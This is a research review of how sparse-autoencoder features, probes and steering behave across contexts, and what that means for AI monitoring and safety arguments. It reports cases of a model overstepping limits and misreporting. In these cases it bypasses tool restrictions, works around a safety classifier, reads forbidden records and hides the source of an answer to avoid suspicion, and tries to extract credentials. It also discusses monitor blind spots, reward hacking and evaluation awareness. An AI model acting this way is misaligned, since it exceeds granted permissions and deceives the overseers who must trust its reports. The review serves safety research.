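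By their criteria, about a quarter of the features in two Gemma models, and a fifth of those in Llama 3.1 8B, promoted a coherent set of output tokens. In Llama, early features mostly matched input tokens and late features mostly matched output tokens. A description of the inputs that activate a feature is therefore often little help in predicting its effect on the output, and vice versa.

Liu and Deng checked the predictions by removing up to 100 of the coherent features in each of 16 layers. They compared each one with a control feature that had a decoder direction of similar length and was active at the same place in the same text. In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer, removing the coherent feature changed the predicted token's score more than removing the control did. The typical change was 0.8 to 7.1 for the coherent features and at most 0.13 for the controls.

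This is good evidence that many features have the effect predicted from their weights. But Liu and Deng tested each feature only on the text that activated it most, so the results can't show whether the effect is the same in other texts. The weights also give only the direct effect. A feature in an early or middle layer can influence the output by many other routes, and these depend on the text.

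Some features seem to work mainly by directing attention. Liu and Deng identified features whose weights should strongly influence which positions the next layer attends to. Removing these features changed the attention pattern more than removing a control did in at least 93% of pairs at every layer tested. Such a feature's effect on the output should vary with context, because it depends on the information at those positions.

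### Features that steer and features that don't

Removing a feature tests what it contributes at its normal strength, while steering often makes it much stronger. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce Templeton and colleagues' steering results in Llama 3.1 8B, using publicly available SAEs with about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers.

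Several features steered the model as their labels suggested:

- A feature for coffee changed the continuation of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee. Suppressing it removed coffee from an answer about Swedish breakfasts.
- A feature for regret and sadness turned a cheerful continuation about summer into a sorrowful one, and did the same for "The best thing that ever happened to me was".
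- A feature for "would have" and similar phrases made the model speak hypothetically, even about photosynthesis.
- A feature for lists turned a description of photosynthesis into a labelled list.

The regret and "would have" features are the best evidence of stable effects, because they worked on prompts that favored different continuations or were unrelated to the features' labels.

Other features failed in different ways. One labeled "references to coffee" was active on the letters "coff", including in "coffin". When the team suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead. The feature's effect matched what activated it, and only the label was wrong. A feature for "pigeons and airborne topics" made the model name the American robin as an example of a bird at all three strengths the team tried.

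A feature's effect also depended on how strongly it was applied. With a tennis feature at a low setting, the model's answer for its favourite sport changed from baseball to soccer, and it became tennis only at twice that setting. With a feature for the effects of coffee on health, the output mentioned coffee at a setting of 5 but "a simple cup of hot tea" at 6 and 8. The grammar also began to get worse at 8.

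Ronge and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate what can happen, so we can't infer a success rate from them. They also used a single random seed, so the soccer result could mean that the feature made "tennis" more likely, but not likely enough for the model to pick it in that run. Measuring the scores of "tennis" and "soccer" would have shown whether this happened.

Choosing features by their effect on the output should make steering more likely to work. Hoang and colleagues describe *SAEs Are Good for Steering If You Select the Right Features*, a 2025 study in which Dana Arad and two colleagues separated features that mainly capture patterns in the input from those with an understandable effect on the output. They also cite a benchmark on which simpler methods often steered better than SAE features did. Even a direction that steers well on ordinary prompts can stop working in a new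 context, as the "yes" direction did when its effect reversed after the chakras conversation.

### What a probe reads and what drives the answer

A probe can read information that the model doesn't use. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested for this with a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They told the model to answer incorrectly when labeling factual statements "True" or "False". They then ranked the features of an SAE in two ways: by how closely each feature's decoder direction matched the probe's direction, and by how much a tiny change in the feature's activity would affect the model's preference for "True" over "False". The top 100 features in each ranking had only 12 in common, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

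They then removed groups of 16 features and counted how many answers changed:

| Features removed | Answers that changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| High on both lists | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Closest to the probe's direction | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Largest effect of a tiny change | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Largest actual contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

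Features that pointed in the probe's direction changed the probe's score more than the shared features did, but they changed only half as many answers. With 54 shared features, the proportion of changed answers rose to 27%.

The fourth row complicates the contrast between reading and driving. The probe's score is roughly the sum of fᵢ(w · dᵢ) over all features, where fᵢ is a feature's activity and w · dᵢ measures how well its direction dᵢ matches the probe's weights w. A feature with a match of 0.9 and an activity of 0.1 adds 0.09, while one with a match of 0.3 and an activity of 10 adds 3. The group of features that Tiwari and colleagues chose by contributions of this kind had the largest effect on both the probe and the answers. Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18% of answers, so the model did use some of what the probe read. But the probe's weights alone are not enough to identify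 the important features.

Removing the shared features didn't make the model more honest. In one test, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The effect of each feature also depended on which others had been removed. The share of changed answers rose to 31% with 96 features removed, then fell to 10% with 126 removed, because the last ones had been pushing answers in the opposite direction. The study covered one layer of one model, and every statement came with the instruction to deceive, so it doesn't show whether the same features drive the answers when the model is trying to be truthful.

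## What does context dependence do to oversight that relies on feature labels?

An investigator looking for clues and a company trying to show that its model is safe may both rely on the label of a feature, but they need different things from it. If the label is wrong, the investigator wastes some time on a false lead, whereas the company might release a dangerous model. Each of the main uses depends on a different sense of "meaning":

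| Use | What has to be true | What a new context can do |
|---|---|---|
| Finding unknown problems in an audit | The activation condition fits the label in at least some texts | Suggest a false lead or hide a problem |
| Watching for a known concept in deployment | The feature's content fits the label: activity is good evidence of the concept | Cause false alarms and misses |
| Arguing that a model is safe because a feature stayed silent | Silence has content too: the feature would have been active if there had been a problem | Make silence uninformative |
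| Steering | The downstream effect fits the label | Weaken or reverse the effect |

### Finding problems that nobody has named yet

Samuel Marks and colleagues tested the first use in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to do whatever it believed would score highly with a reward model, a program that scores a language model's answers during training. This included things that its training had never rewarded. Four teams who knew nothing about this objective then investigated the model. Three worked it out, using SAE features, searches of the training data and attempts to provoke revealing behaviour. The fourth, which had access to neither the model's internals nor its training data, did not.

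The labels only had to suggest where to look, and the teams could check their suspicions in other ways. Marks and colleagues also knew the right answer, which nobody does in a real audit. The exercise doesn't show how much the SAE features contributed, because the successful teams could also search the training data.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. One of their examples comes from a study of how a model writes a rhyming couplet. Just after the model finished the first line, which ended in "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" became active, and the second line ended with that word. This suggested that the model had planned its rhyme, and the researchers confirmed it by intervening on the model. The finding didn't depend on whether the feature was also active in every other text about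 rabbits.

Researchers have also used SAE features to find which properties of an answer predicted that people would prefer it, in data used to train language models. They found that people often preferred toxic answers. Once a feature has suggested a concept like "toxic", researchers can look for the concept in the answers themselves and ignore the feature. Peng and colleagues point out that this check can expose an unreliable feature, whereas unreliability does direct harm when features are used for detection or steering.

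The second step protects an audit from false leads but not from misses. If a feature is inactive in the one kind of conversation where a model misbehaves, investigators have nothing to check. Labels therefore need to be much more accurate when investigators conclude that a model is safe because an audit found nothing than when the audit finds a problem.

### Watching for a known concept

Anthropic used SAE features to monitor the training of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it made available to selected organisations in April 2026. The model's system card, a published assessment of its abilities and risks, describes the procedure. Researchers chose features for concepts such as deception, distress and reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. They sampled transcripts from training, recorded each feature's highest activity in each one, and flagged the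 transcript if that value was in the top 1% compared with a reference set.

Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts into groups. The researchers discarded groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it, and reviewed the most worrying of the rest themselves. They therefore didn't rely on the labels alone, which dealt with the problem of the spy novel from the first section. In one transcript, the model couldn't complete a task in a web browser with the tools it had, so it opened the application finder and used it to run commands directly. Features for "security bypass" and "snooping" were active as it did so.

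In another case, the labels fit what activated the features but could still mislead. A safety classifier stopped the model from writing a dangerous permissions setting into a script. The model agreed with the classifier, then planned to leave a place in the script where the user could add the setting. Features for secrecy and policy violations became active, although the text mentioned neither. But a second tool, which turns activations into short descriptions, suggested that the model considered its workaround legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked getting around a check, not a belief that this was wrong. This reading is tentative because the tool can invent details, but the labels alone did not justify inferring guilty intent.

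Reviewing flagged transcripts reveals false alarms, but not how many problems the features missed. A monitor that uses a feature's highest activity in a transcript also raises more false alarms on longer transcripts. If each harmless token independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of pushing a feature above the threshold, a harmless transcript of 1,000 tokens has a 1% chance of a false alarm, and one of 50,000 tokens has a 39% chance. A higher threshold for long transcripts would reduce false alarms, but the monitor would miss more real cases. A reference set with transcripts of similar length would at least show how large the problem is.

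### How often do features and probes miss?

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how often a feature activates on text that closely resembles passages known to activate it. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 short passages that activate the feature and asked for ten new passages with the same property. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new passages that activate it. The language model never saw the feature's label, so an inaccurate label couldn't cause a low score.

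They applied this to an SAE with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features that scored highly on a standard test of interpretability, 82 were active on at most half of the new passages, and 23 were active on at most a fifth. The quality of the new passages doesn't explain these failures, because people who compared 62 of the failed passages with a feature's real examples rated 79% of them "indistinguishable", close to the 83% for real examples.

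About 6% of these features had a clear theme but missed at least half of the passages that fitted it. Most features scored well, with averages of 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for SAEs with a million. Larger SAEs may have room for more specific labels, but on this evidence their features are less dependable.

These scores probably overstate how well the labels would work for monitoring. Tian and colleagues used new passages of only about 20 tokens each and did not place them in the middle of a long conversation. They also left out rare features and features that often turned off when they shortened the original examples. Together these two rules excluded about four fifths of the features they sampled from the million-feature SAE, including many of those most likely to depend on a longer context.

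If individual features miss too much, a classifier could combine several of them. An alternative is to train a probe directly on the model's activations. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two approaches in 2025 on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Peng and colleagues report that the classifiers based on SAE features did no better than the plain probes, even when examples were scarce or some training labels were wrong. One likely reason is that an SAE only approximates the activations, so its features contain less information than the activations.

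The gap between SAE features and plain probes was clearer when the kind of text changed. In 2025, Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained classifiers to recognise harmful requests, then tested them on similar requests and on requests from different sources, including attempts to trick the model. Plain probes were almost perfect on both. A single SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples well. A combination of about 20 features fitted them and did well on similar requests, but did clearly worse on the new kinds. Training an SAE on chat data narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The team later gave SAE research a lower priority.

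This is the comparison most relevant to monitoring, because a monitor will always receive requests unlike those in its training data. But it covers only harmful requests, which may be easy for probes to detect because the harm is usually visible in the text. Lying is harder to detect. *Liars' Bench* (2025) tested three ways of detecting lies, with and without access to the model's internals, on more than 70,000 lies and honest answers from four open models. Its seven datasets differ in why the model lies and what it lies about. All three methods had systematic gaps, especially where the transcript alone doesn't reveal whether the model lied.

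People most need a monitor that reads activations for those lies, since a careful reader could catch many of the others. Plain probes therefore don't solve the problem of context either, and the direction that Lampinen and colleagues found for factual answers even reversed during some conversations. The comparisons give good reason to prefer a probe to an SAE feature when the concept is known in advance, but little reason to trust either in an untested setting.

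### What silence is worth

In one transcript, Claude Mythos Preview had instructions not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. It wrote a search query that was too broad, and the results included the answer. The model submitted this answer without disclosing its source and widened the margin of error to avoid looking suspicious. No worrying features were active when it wrote the query, which Anthropic took as a sign that the leak was an accident. Features related to cheating became active once the answer appeared.

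The later activity makes the earlier inactivity more informative, because it shows that such features can work in this conversation. The evidence still isn't conclusive, because features can behave differently in code and prose. The model was writing a database query while the features were inactive and reasoning in ordinary language when they became active.

Bayes' rule shows how much the value of silence depends on the hit rate, the share of real cases in which a monitor raises an alarm. With h for the hit rate and f for the false alarm rate,

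odds of deception after silence = odds before × (1 − h) / (1 − f)

Suppose that a model deceives its user in 1% of conversations, and that a monitor has a false alarm rate of 2%. Its hit rate is 90% in short conversations, where its developers tested it, but only 40% in long ones:

| | Short conversations | Long conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 90% | 40% |
| Chance of deception after an alarm | 31% | 17% |
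| Chance of deception after silence | 0.10% | 0.61% |

In short conversations, the monitor's silence reduces the odds of deception by a factor of almost ten. In long ones, it reduces them by a factor of only 1.6, and the remaining risk is six times as high as the developers think. Among 10,000 long conversations, the monitor would be silent in 9,762, and 60 of those would contain deception. Alarms also become less informative in long conversations, but people can investigate an alarm.

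Monitoring more conversations helps only if the misses are independent. Suppose a model has deceived its users in ten long conversations, and the monitor has a 60% chance of missing each deception. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing all ten is only 0.6%. But the monitor could have the same overall miss rate because its feature works perfectly in 40% of settings and never in the rest. If all ten deceptions then happened in the same setting, the chance of missing all of them would be 60%. Failures due to context are likely to follow this second pattern, in which case a developer who assumed independence would be far too confident of catching at least one deception.

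The difference matters for any general argument that a model is safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that, given the company's alignment assessment, severe and pervasive misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers didn't intend) is unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The report treats misalignment that appears only in some contexts separately, and lists as a limitation that it may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects. These assessments also include many tests of behaviour, so the argument doesn't rest on silent features alone. But those tests can miss the same contexts, and they then add less than an independent source of evidence would.

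### Steering to test an explanation

Developers steer a model during an assessment to find out why it behaves as it does. In another transcript from the system card, Claude Mythos Preview lacked the credentials it needed to sign a code change, so it tried to extract them from the memory of a running program. A feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active. One might expect strengthening this feature to make the model more reckless and weakening it to make the model safer.

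Weakening the feature and strengthening it both reduced the model's search for credentials. When Anthropic weakened the feature, the model tended to work on the task by ordinary means. When Anthropic strengthened it, the model often called the task unsafe and refused. In some other settings, a moderate increase made the bad behaviour more common, and refusals replaced it only at higher strengths. The company suggests that the feature represents both the act and disapproval of it, so a small increase introduces the idea of the act and a large one triggers a refusal. The label accurately describes when the feature activates, but it is a poor predictor of how the feature affects the model's behaviour.

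The company also found that the effects of individual features often changed during the later stages of training. The results of a steering test on one version of a model may therefore not apply to the next.

Researchers can also use steering to study evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only because it suspects a test, its good results are weak evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use. Anthropic suppressed directions related to this awareness in an earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview. The model became somewhat more willing to help with misuse and to follow an operator's harmful instructions, while deception and power-seeking changed little.

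The company had found much the same in Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, and considered two explanations. The model might be less careful in real use, when it doesn't suspect a test. Or wondering whether it is being tested might be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would also wonder in real use. If the second explanation is right, the steering removed a useful habit, and we can't infer anything about hidden bad behaviour from its effect. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thought it should not be difficult to find out which explanation is right.

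The most recent assessments leave a similar gap. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from Anthropic's automated tests, and a judge scored how far internal signs of evaluation awareness were connected to something the model did. The score was 6 or more out of 10 in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. The criticism is fair. Even when a judge finds a plausible connection between an active feature and a choice, only an intervention can show whether the model would have chosen differently without that feature.

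### Checks and their costs

The most direct check is to measure the monitor's hit rate in contexts like those where it will be used. Developers can place known lies late in long conversations, in role-play and in code, and count how many the monitor catches. Estimating a hit rate to within about 10 percentage points takes roughly 100 lies per context, or about 1,000 for ten contexts. Running these tests takes less effort than confirming that each false statement is a lie rather than a mistake. Lies that a developer has prompted may also look different inside the model from lies it tells without being prompted to.

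Developers can also review a random sample of conversations that the monitor did not flag. With the figures for long conversations above, a reviewer would need to read about 490 of these for a 95% chance of finding at least one deception. If the monitor worked as well as it does in short conversations, the number would be about 2,900. Both figures assume that the reviewer recognises every deception, but *Liars' Bench* includes lies that can't be identified from the transcript alone.

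A second detector helps if it fails in different contexts from the first. If two monitors each catch 60% of deceptions and their misses are independent, at least one raises an alarm in 84% of deceptions, and both do in 36%. It makes sense to accuse a model of deception only when both raise an alarm, and to be reassured only when neither does. Anthropic looked for evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos Preview with a probe and with the tool that describes activations in words. The two agreed only weakly, so the company chose its illustrative examples from transcripts that both had flagged. This makes the examples more convincing, but the weak agreement also means that at least one of the methods is often wrong.

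The best place to test a label by intervention is the setting where the label will be used. Anthropic did this for destructive actions, such as deleting files that the user hadn't asked the model to delete. Researchers cut real transcripts off just before the action, steered the model and had it continue each one many times. Steering with the directions for "peaceful" and "relaxed" made destructive actions more common, apparently because the model deliberated less. Most people would guess the opposite from the labels, and a test on unrelated prompts might not have revealed this effect.

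Such experiments need many continuations for each transcript, at several strengths and in both directions, and a control direction of the same size. They are too slow to run on every conversation, and they can confirm that a feature affects behaviour but not what it represents. A feature that reliably changes behaviour can still be active for harmless reasons. Developers who want to use the same feature for monitoring and steering therefore need to test both what it represents and how it affects behaviour, and repeat those tests when further training changes the model.
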